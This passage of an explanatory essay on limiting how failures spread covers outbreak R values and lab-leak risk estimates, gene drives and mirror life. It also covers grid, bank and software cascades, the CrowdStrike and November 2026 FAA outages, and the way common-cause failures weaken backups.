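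The average outbreak has 5 cases if R is 0.8, 20 if it is 0.95 and 100 if it is 0.99. Small errors therefore matter a lot when R is close to 1. Someone who estimates R at 0.95 when it is really 0.99 will expect only a fifth of the true average number of cases. Outbreaks also vary widely in size. If infections happen independently, about 45% of escapes with an R of 0.8 go no further than the first worker, while a few long chains of infection raise the average to 5.

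When R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth stops only when immunity, quarantine or a shortage of people brings R below 1. If each case infects two others when nobody is immune, R falls to 1 once half the population is immune. In general, the share that must be immune is 1 − 1/R, where R is the starting value. That share is a third if R starts at 1.5 and 80% if it starts at 5. Infections continue after that point because people who are already ill still infect others. In the simplest model, in which everyone mixes with everyone else, a virus that starts with an R of 1.5 eventually infects about 58% of the population.

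An R below 1 therefore limits an outbreak only under certain conditions. R depends on the virus, crowding, immunity and how quickly people notice that they are ill. If R is 0.9 and people start having 20% more contacts, it rises to 1.08 and the outbreak can grow.

### Expected deaths from one laboratory

Virologists in the early 2010s altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which they use as stand-ins for people. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two other kinds of virus more contagious or more deadly. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and showed a way to estimate the risk from such experiments.

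They started with how often laboratory workers infect themselves. American laboratories that handled the most tightly regulated pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. The chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic was 10–20% in a computer simulation and 5–60% in simpler models. Multiplying 0.2% by 5% and by 60% gives each laboratory a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per year of starting a pandemic.

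To estimate the death toll, they assumed that the virus would infect 24–38% of the world's seven billion people, as earlier influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The 60% is about the death rate among known human cases of H5N1. They estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since 1% of 24% of seven billion is about 17 million, and only 17 million leads to their final answer. A 0.01% chance of 17 million deaths comes to about 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory per year, and a 0.1% chance of 1.4 billion comes to 1.4 million.

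No actual year would match these averages. The laboratory would start no pandemic in at least 998 years out of 1,000, and in a year when it did, the toll would be in the tens of millions or more.

Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had done some of the ferret experiments. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he calculated, by contrast, that ten people working there would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. He gave no death toll, but thought that both the assumed spread and the 60% death rate were unrealistic.

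The two estimates of the yearly chance differ by a factor of about 40 million. It breaks down as follows:

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory per year, before special precautions | 0.2% | 0.014%, because none of the reported infections involved a virus | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | No adjustment | Cut infections to a tenth | 10 |
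| Vaccinating the staff | No adjustment | Cuts infections by 65% | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No adjustment | Cut infections by 80% | 5 |
| Infected staff give off less virus | No adjustment | Cuts spread to a hundredth | 100 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Cuts spread to a hundredth | 100 |
| The virus suits ferrets better than people | No adjustment | Halves spread | 2 |

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed nearly every row. Fouchier had treated zero viral infections in 70,000 worker-years as showing a rate below one in 70,000, but by the rule of three the upper limit is three in 70,000. Many of those years came from laboratories that worked with bacteria or at other safety levels. The factor of 10 for better equipment was arbitrary. The infection rate of 0.2% came from laboratories that often vaccinated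 and treated their staff, so reducing it again for vaccines and drugs counted the same protection twice. Clinical data suggested that vaccination and drugs together would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

Quarantine works only if somebody notices the infection. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine cannot cut the chance of spread by much more than a factor of ten, even if it works perfectly for the other nine. It also has to cover people exposed outside the laboratory where the material was first handled. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe or uncontaminated, and the precautions there could not protect people in the laboratory that received it.

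Some evidence supports Fouchier. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, note that none of the 11 laboratory infections reported in the United States from 2004 to 2010 spread to anyone else. But zero out of 11 is compatible with a chance of spread as high as 24%, and none of the 11 involved a virus, let alone one that passes easily through the air. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a laboratory's extra precautions deserve some weight, and left impartial assessors to decide how much.

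An independent estimate is closer to theirs. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this kind of research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic. Even the bottom of that range is more than 600,000 times Fouchier's highest figure for one laboratory, and the number of laboratories can't explain a gap that large. Fouchier's result is also hard to accept because it is so small. As with the collider arguments, when a calculated chance is this small, the chance that one of the assumptions is wrong matters far more than the calculation.

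Fouchier also pointed out that natural influenza pandemics happen about every 30 years. At the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, it would take about 30 laboratories to match that rate. But natural pandemics will happen whether or not the experiments are done, so the comparison cannot show that an additional risk is worth taking. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted to compare the experiments with other influenza research that the same money could fund, most of which carries little or no pandemic risk. They added that if little can be learned about people from a virus adapted to ferrets, as Fouchier's last adjustment implies, the experiments are also less useful for predicting pandemics.

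### Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient

Another approach is to change the organism so that it cannot live outside the laboratory. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, redesigned proteins that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to survive so that they work properly only with an amino acid that does not occur in nature. Researchers supply the amino acid, and bacteria that escape should die without it.

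In the best strains, no bacterium escaped this dependence in 14 days. The test could have detected an escape rate of 2.2 × 10⁻¹², or about two in a trillion. That rate is about 4,500 times lower than the US National Institutes of Health guideline of one in 100 million, as quoted in *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*.

But a 10,000-litre industrial tank with a billion bacteria per millilitre holds 10¹⁶ of them. At the detection limit of 2.2 × 10⁻¹², that would mean 22,000 escapees. (The rule of three triples this to about 66,000, because the detection limit corresponds to one escapee among all the cells tested.) At the official guideline there could be 100 million. The true number might be zero, but to show with 95% confidence that a full tank would produce fewer than one on average, researchers would have to test three tanks' worth of bacteria and find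 no escapees.

Published escape rates often depend as much on the size of the test as on the organism. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* describes 18 newer strains that depend on the drug theophylline, with escape rates between about 2 and 29 per million. Most of those figures were the lowest rates the tests could detect, so the strains may be much safer than the figures suggest.

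A bacterium that survives without its nutrient still has to compete with other bacteria. An earlier version of the *E. coli* produced some survivors after four to seven days, but they grew poorly. When Mandell and colleagues mixed them with *E. coli* that did not need the nutrient, using 100 survivors for each competitor, the competitors took over within eight hours. In nature, such survivors would probably dwindle, meaning their R would be below 1.

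Mandell and colleagues warn that a low escape rate in the laboratory is necessary but not enough to keep bacteria contained. Bacteria can also escape by finding the nutrient they were made to depend on, or by picking up working genes from wild relatives. Older strains that depended on natural nutrients grew well on the remains of dead bacteria. Making one such strain depend on a second natural nutrient left its escape rate almost unchanged, at about nine in a billion.

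### Genes that spread through wild populations

Some engineered genes are meant to spread. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so most or nearly all offspring inherit it. Biologists hope to use gene drives against malaria by altering the mosquitoes that carry it.

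Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, give the condition for a rare drive to become more common:

f × (1 + P) > 1

Here P is the chance that the copying works, and f is how well a carrier reproduces compared with a wild animal. The left-hand side plays the same role as R. If copying works half the time and carriers have 10% fewer offspring, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the drive spreads. In published experiments P ranged from 0.37 to 0.99. Even at 0.37, a drive could spread if its carriers had up to 27% fewer offspring.

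In simulations by Noble and colleagues, resistance kept a gene drive from reaching every animal but did not keep it from spreading widely. Some scientists had suggested that resistance would act as a safeguard, because mutations can stop a drive from copying itself. When copying worked half the time, releasing ten animals carrying the drive into a population of 500 almost guaranteed that it would take hold. More than half the population had to be resistant from the start to keep the drive's average peak below 10%. In a simulation of five linked populations, the drive was almost certain to spread from one to another with just one migrant every two generations.

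These results come from models that leave out much of the ecology and cover only drives that alter a population. Drives that shrink a population might die out locally before reaching the next one. A gene can also spread without doing much harm, and Noble and colleagues expect most laboratory drives to have little effect on ecosystems. They worry more that an accidental release would turn the public against projects that could save millions of people from malaria.

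Noble, Min and colleagues (2019), in *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, propose a gene drive that eventually stops spreading. They split the drive into a chain of parts, for example C, B and A. C helps B to spread, and B helps A, which carries the useful gene. Nothing helps C, so natural selection gradually removes it. B then stops spreading and disappears, followed by A.

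A simulation modeled a row of five populations, with the altered animals released into the first. The daisy chain carried the useful gene to almost every animal in the first population, about 80% in the second, about 20% in the third and almost none in the last two. An ordinary self-spreading drive reached nearly every animal in all five.

This limit would also fail if DNA moved from one part of the chain to another and closed the chain into a loop, which Noble and colleagues call a "daisy necklace". A necklace would keep spreading like an ordinary drive. They wrote that existing technology could not yet make daisy chains safe, and they designed less similar DNA sequences to make such an exchange less likely. They also wanted tests in large animal populations. A simulation that leaves out the exchange of DNA cannot show how often a necklace would form.

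Other gene drive designs spread only when carriers make up more than a certain share of the population. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) modelled several of these in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*. The threshold would help contain accidents, because a few escaped insects would fall well below it and their drive would die out. A daisy chain, by contrast, starts spreading from a small release and stops later.

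### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists advised against creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist, because they could find no reliable way to limit the harm the bacteria might do. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because too many molecules would have to switch at once. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the ability to make one was at least ten years away.

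They argue that the usual limits on bacteria depend on the shapes of molecules. Immune systems often recognise invaders by shape, and in experiments mirror proteins have not reliably triggered antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and persist in the environment between hosts. Its R could stay above 1 in many species at once because there would be little immunity to lower it.

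Adamala and colleagues then considered safeguards. They accepted that scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on a synthetic nutrient, but evolution or human error could defeat this, and somebody could later remove the dependence on purpose. High-containment laboratories have accidents. Antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. The group had experience of genetic containment, as it included George Church, who had worked on the *E. coli* that needs a synthetic nutrient.

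They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. This is an extreme form of Kletz's advice to hold less of a dangerous chemical, because the only safe amount of mirror organisms to hold would be none. They did not want to restrict most work on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make long-lasting medicines, and they saw few benefits that required a whole mirror bacterium.

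A mirror bacterium might starve because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues agree that this would be a disadvantage, but argue that many environments, including the bodies of possible hosts, contain enough nutrients without handedness to support common bacteria. This makes spread plausible, but nobody can measure the R of an organism that does not exist, so we don't know how far it would spread. The group called its analysis "necessarily uncertain".

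Nobody can prove that any action is harmless, including creating a new organism. But the case against mirror bacteria rests on a specific mechanism, and experiments support parts of it. Researchers can safely test more of it by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, without building a mirror organism. Most of the group that analysed the danger had been sceptical of it beforehand.

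Others worry about exaggerating the risks. A workshop listed by the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University included a session on alternative perspectives, and asked how safety rules could keep up "without overhyping risks or stifling beneficial work". This concern is fair for rules on mirror molecules, which are already useful, but it is a weaker reason to allow work on a complete mirror organism, which has small foreseeable benefits.

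By 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, could say that nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea". Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the remark but adds that preventing it is proving harder than people might expect. Think Global Health reports that researchers, funders and policymakers have signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The article argues that governments now need to turn this into lasting policy, because voluntary restraint would not stop a determined person once the technology existed. In June 2026 some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

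In November 2026, the research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* for officials who might be new to the idea. Glickstein and colleagues (2026) write that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, and describe the policy discussion as still emerging. The same month, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that detecting mirror life may now be possible. Earlier detection would allow more time to respond, but Adamala and colleagues expected any response to prevent only a fraction of the harm once mirror bacteria were spreading in the wild.

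## Dividing a system so that failures stay local

Engineers call it a cascade when one failure in a connected system, such as a power grid, sets off others. They try to limit cascades by dividing the system into parts, but this works only if a failure cannot spread between them.

### How a cascade spreads

Suppose ten power lines feed a city. Each carries 85 units of power and can carry at most 100. If one line fails, the other nine take over its load and carry about 94 units each. If a second fails before anyone cuts demand, the remaining eight have to carry about 106 each, so they all fail and the city loses power. If each line had started at 91 units, the first failure would have been enough to cause the blackout.

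Grid operators try to keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one component. On 14 August 2003, an electricity company in Ohio lost track of its spare capacity because the alarm software in its control room had stopped working and nobody had noticed. Three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down within about 35 minutes. Their load moved to other lines, and soon afterwards failures spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes. Some 50 million people lost power, according to the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004). Québec kept its power because its links to its neighbours use direct current. The converters on such links pass only as much power as the operators set, so a surge on one side does not spread to the other.

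Repeated requests can also overload computer networks. A program that gets no answer usually sends the request again, so a slow server receives more requests just when it can handle fewer. If a request passes through three layers of software and each layer sends it up to three times, one click can produce 27 requests to the last server.

### How much connection is too much

Some systems depend on each other. A power station may need a computer network to control it, and the computers need electricity. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled two such networks in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). Every node relies on one node in the other network, and it works only if that partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. They removed nodes at random and followed the failures back and forth between the networks until no more nodes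 failed.

If the links are random, the share S of nodes still working at the end satisfies

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

Here p is the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and k is the average number of links per node. The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the part of its network that still works. It is squared because the node's partner has to pass the same test. For a network that depends on no other, the formula is the same without the square. With four links per node, the results are:

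| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | almost none |
| 70% | 9% | almost none |

The single network shrinks gradually. The interdependent pair also seems to hold up at first, but then one more percentage point of damage destroys everything that is left. The change is abrupt, as when water rises above a seawall, and an operator who has seen only smaller failures would have little warning of it.

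Real infrastructure may be less fragile than this. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali et al., 2017) compared this kind of model with more detailed ones of a power grid and its communications. In nearly all the detailed versions, closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable, because better communications helped operators control a cascade. The abrupt collapse depends on the harsh assumption that a node fails as soon as its partner does, but a power station with batteries and manual controls can run for a while without its computer network.

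Links between two networks of the same kind can also help, up to a point. Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and E. A. Leicht (2012), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled networks in which load builds up at each node until the node reaches its capacity and sheds the load onto its neighbours. Adding a few links between two separate networks made the largest cascades in each one rarer, because each could pass some of its excess load to the other. Adding many links made large cascades more common again, because cascades could spread from one network to the other and the extra links let the combined system carry more load, which could feed larger cascades.

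A grid with too few links to its neighbours may be unable to import enough power in a shortage. During the winter storm of February 2021, Texas, which runs its own grid, could import only a little over one gigawatt from its neighbours, while at the worst point its operator had to cut off about 20 gigawatts of demand. Grids just to the east and north were also short of power, but they could import much more and made smaller cuts.

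Banks face a similar choice when they lend to each other. Suppose that each of ten banks has £10 million to absorb losses. A bank that loses more than this fails, and the rest of its loss falls equally on the banks that lent to it. The number of failures depends on who lends to whom:

| Lending pattern | One bank loses £55 million | One bank loses £120 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 bank fails | 10 banks fail |
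| Two separate groups of five | 5 banks fail | 5 banks fail |
| A ring, with each bank lending to one other | 5 banks fail | 10 banks fail |

In the first pattern, one bank absorbs £10 million of a £55 million loss and the other nine share the remaining £45 million, so each pays £5 million, which it can afford. If the loss is £120 million, each of the nine has to pay about £12 million, which is more than any of them can afford. The threshold is £100 million, the most that all ten banks can absorb together.

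In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved in a model that dense lending between banks is the most stable pattern when shocks are small. When shocks exceed a threshold, it becomes one of the least stable, and weakly connected groups of banks do better. The model leaves out panic and forced sales, which can spread losses between banks that have never lent to each other.

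Separation doesn't reduce the original loss. When one bank in the example loses £120 million, the ten linked banks absorb £100 million, and depositors or taxpayers lose the other £20 million. Splitting the banks into two separate groups saves five of them but leaves outsiders to cover £70 million. That may be worthwhile for a regulator who mainly fears losing the whole banking system at once.

### Cells, random pairs and circuit breakers

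Large internet companies often divide a service into cells, which are complete copies of the service that each handle some of the customers. With ten equal cells, a fault inside one affects a tenth of the customers. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one error can damage before something stops it. Cells cost more to run than a single large system because each needs its own spare capacity. They also need a component that directs customers to the right cell, and if all the cells share it, its failure can stop the whole service.

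A company can further reduce how many customers lose service in a failure by giving each customer a random combination of servers. Colm MacCárthaigh, an engineer at Amazon, describes this in *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*. Eight servers can form 28 different pairs. Suppose one customer's requests crash every server they reach. If all customers share all eight servers, everyone loses service. If the company has split the servers into four fixed pairs, a quarter of customers lose service. With random pairs, only about one customer in 28, or 4%, has the same two servers as that customer and loses service. Another 43% share one server with that customer and can still use their other one, and the remaining 54% are unaffected.

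With more servers, the overlap almost disappears. Amazon's service for looking up internet addresses has 2,048 virtual servers and gives each customer four, so there are about 730 billion possible combinations.

The method works only if customers' software tries the second server when the first fails, and the second has room for the extra work. The company also must not respond to the crash by moving the troublesome customer to healthy servers, because that would crash them as well. When servers break by chance, random pairs are no better on average than fixed pairs. With random pairs, about one customer in 28 loses service whenever any two of the eight servers break. With fixed pairs, there is a six-in-seven chance that nobody loses service and a one-in-seven chance that a quarter of customers do.

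A circuit breaker limits a cascade by cutting a connection when something crosses a preset level. In a house, it cuts the current before the wires overheat. In software, it stops a program from calling a server that has failed several times in a row, so repeated requests don't build up. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% before mid-afternoon. Power grids automatically disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied. In each case the operator accepts a small interruption straight away, and somebody has to choose the level in advance. If it is too low, the breaker causes needless interruptions, and if it is too high, the cascade may already have spread before the breaker acts.

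Companies also limit the harm from their own changes by releasing them in stages. They might send an update to 1% of machines, wait, and then send it to 10% before everyone else gets it. This works well for faults that appear quickly and on most machines, but much less well for rare ones. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of including an affected one. By the rule of three, the company would need about 30,000 machines for a 95% chance. Staging also doesn't catch faults that appear only after the release is complete, such as one triggered by the last day of the year.

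### When every part runs the same software

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, which was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost a total of $5.4 billion.

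The update was a small data file that described suspicious behaviour for CrowdStrike's software to look for. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file called for a comparison with the 21st item in a list, but the software supplied only 20 items. The software tried to read past the end of the list, and because it ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed. Earlier files had never used the 21st item, so the mismatch had caused no trouble in tests or in months of use.

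CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had been switched off, but many of the others crashed each time they restarted and could not download the correction. Technicians had to repair them one at a time.

A company with data centres in Tokyo, London and New York could survive a flood or a power cut in any one city, but if all three ran CrowdStrike on Windows, one file could stop them all. Apple and Linux machines kept working because the file was only for Windows. A backup computer with the same software as the main one would have crashed too, which makes this a common-cause failure. Several AI systems built on one model could share a flaw in the same way.

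A company could limit the damage from a faulty update by using two different security products, each on half its machines. Suppose each product has a 1% chance per year of a disastrous update. With one product, the company has a 1% chance of losing every machine. With two, it has about a 2% chance of losing half and, if the faults are independent, a one-in-10,000 chance of losing everything in the same year. The average loss is the same, and the company has to buy and maintain two products. As with the explosives stores, this makes sense mainly for a business that could not recover from losing everything.

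Releasing CrowdStrike's faulty data file to 1% of machines first would have limited the damage to roughly 85,000 machines, because the crash came almost immediately. The company already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent data files to everyone at once so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. After the crash, it introduced staged releases for data files.

### The air traffic failure of November 2026

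The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs high-altitude flights from 22 regional centres, so an accident at one should affect only part of the country. But the centres receive much of their radar and radio information through a shared telecommunications network, which the contractor L3Harris owns and operates. In 2026 L3Harris was replacing the network's old copper wires with fibre-optic lines. Each site needed a new router to translate between the old equipment and the new.

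One of the sites was a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. Great Bend Post's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026) reports what FAA head Bryan Bedford later told Congress. Technicians tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. On Friday 13 November a technician tried again and had trouble configuring it because the main fibre-optic line had an undetected fault. According to Bedford, the technician "ultimately forced it through", and the router began flooding the network with messages over a backup copper line.

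The FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This rate is low, but it was too much for the network's older routers, which MPR News' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026) describes as 25 years old. From about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres, at times on both the primary and the backup lines.

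The FAA then stopped departures across the whole country, although some radar and radio feeds were still working. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the decision as made "out of an abundance of caution". Like a circuit breaker, the ground stop caused a large and certain disruption to avoid a small chance of a collision, which would have been much worse. Air traffic resumed at 8.15 p.m., ending the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

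The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Delays also continued well beyond the afternoon. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

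The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. A new router put into service in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. It switched off the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones.

The explanations did not fully agree. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the switch from copper to fibre. The next day Bedford told a House committee that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). A day later the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a "loop of data", as ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors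 needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) reports. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, replied that its device had worked exactly as the installer configured it. L3Harris said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it was not the company asked, according to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026). Cisco, which made the old routers, had not commented.

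These accounts may well describe the same chain of events. A faulty line could have led to a bad configuration, which could have exposed an incompatibility between the new router and the old ones. Each company or agency has a reason to stress the part that others were responsible for. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, expected lawsuits and told the Associated Press that it was "in nobody's interest to say what really happened". Duffy admitted that the FAA's oversight had fallen short, and his department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

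The size of the accident depended less on what caused the flood than on why it could spread so far. If the bad router had disrupted only one radio site in Arkansas, it would have been a nuisance. Bedford said that the event had revealed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design, but neither he nor L3Harris has publicly explained why messages from one site could disrupt 17 centres. Bedford also said that the network "breaks every day" somewhere, but that its redundancy usually keeps these failures from disrupting flights. Handling small failures every day can easily lead an organisation to believe that it could handle a large one.

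The contractor had been replacing equipment site by site, which is a kind of staged release, and technicians had installed the same Juniper device at least 68 times without trouble. By the rule of three, 68 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%, and they may not have included any case with both a faulty line and a forced installation. Installing fewer routers at a time also did not reduce the harm that one router could do, because a single router in Arkansas could reach most of the country. CrowdStrike's file, by contrast, crashed only the machine it was on, so sending it to fewer machines would have made that accident smaller. A cap on how many messages any site could send might have kept the router failure local, and so might faster monitoring, since blocking two sites was enough to stop it.

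### Did AI-found flaws cause the other outages?

Within a week of the ground stop, Microsoft's email service, Apple's payment and storage services, Chase bank and a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages. People soon began to look for a common cause.

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one theory of the US outages. Banks and government agencies now use AI models to search their own systems for security flaws. The models find a great many, and attackers have similar tools, so organisations hurry to install fixes. According to three people who spoke to *The Washington Sun*, Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that these rushed fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the report. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence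 committee, also pointed to how quickly AI finds flaws.

On 18 November, the White House said it saw no sign of a coordinated attack, and President Trump described the outages as "individual events". But the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that organisations had been taking systems offline to fix vulnerabilities, and that some systems had not restarted properly when control passed between connected systems. EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026) notes that the official statements did not link any of this to AI.

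Separate organisations can make separate mistakes because they are all under the same pressure, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI created that pressure. The rise in security fixes is some evidence that it did. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 corrected about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Engineers therefore had far more changes to make, but these figures don't show that any particular change caused an outage. The claim that some did comes from anonymous accounts of private conversations.

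The theory fits the air traffic failure badly. The router in El Dorado was part of a long programme to replace copper wires, which L3Harris said was already more than 70% complete. Nobody involved has described the router as a fix for a security flaw.

More fixes would likely cause more outages even if engineers took as much care over each one as before. If each fix had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, the chance of at least one would be about 2% in a month with 170 fixes and about 13% in a month with 1,400. Haste would also increase the chance per fix, and skipping the stages of a release would make each outage larger.

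Staging security updates carries a risk that staging ordinary updates does not, because attackers can exploit a known flaw on every machine still waiting for the fix. That risk is a good reason to shorten the stages, but a weaker reason to skip them. An hour's pause after the first 1% of machines would have been enough to catch CrowdStrike's faulty file.

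## Adding backups and checking whether they fail together

A backup is useful only if it still works after the main component has failed. In the air traffic failure of November 2026, a flood of messages at times disrupted both the primary and backup lines. How much a backup reduces the chance of an accident therefore depends on how often it fails at the same time as the main component.

### What a second unit adds

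Suppose a hospital's emergency generator fails to start in 1% of power cuts. If the hospital buys a second one and the two fail independently, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of power cuts, or one in 10,000. In general, if each of n independent units fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pⁿ.

Engineers like this formula because it lets them claim reliability they could never observe. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of aviation safety, reports that American regulators want each safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Nobody can run a test that long, but if two independent units each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours.

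The multiplication goes wrong if the two generators share a tank of contaminated fuel. To allow for such common-cause failures, engineers often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β (beta) of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and that the rest are independent. For two units,

chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. That is 11 times the figure for independent generators. With more generators, the difference grows:

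| Generators | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if β is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

A third generator reduces the risk by only about 7%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes. If the hospital instead halved β, perhaps by giving each of its two generators a separate fuel tank, the risk would fall by about 45%.

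The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit, as PTC's software manual page *Beta Factor Model* explains. But a flood might reach two generators in a basement and miss a third on the roof, so a third generator in a different place can help much more than the table suggests.

### Thirteen generators at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. When the earthquake of March 2011 cut off outside power, the generators started. The tsunami then left only one able to supply power. If each generator had had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 12 would have been about one in 10²³.

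The plant was designed for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. According to the American Nuclear Society, the water reached 14 to 15 metres, while the plant's operator, TEPCO, puts the tsunami at about 13 metres. Ten of the generators were in basements and needed cooling water from pumps on the shore, which were protected only by the seawall. Water could therefore stop a generator by flooding either the generator or its pumps. It could also cut the power by reaching the electrical connections, relays or controls, all of which TEPCO later examined as possible causes.

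The generator that survived was at Unit 6. It was cooled by air, so it did not need the pumps, and the water around Units 5 and 6 was less than 1.5 metres deep, compared with up to 5.5 metres around Units 1 to 4. It supplied enough power to keep the reactors at Units 5 and 6 cool, while the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Air cooling was not enough on its own, because the plant's two other air-cooled generators were no help after water flooded their switchgear.

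An IAEA mission concluded that Fukushima Daiichi's defence in depth against tsunamis was insufficient. Putting more backup generators in the basements that flooded would not have improved it. The tsunami was about as high at Onagawa, further north on the same coast, but that plant was designed for a 13.6-metre tsunami, and its reactors shut down safely.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

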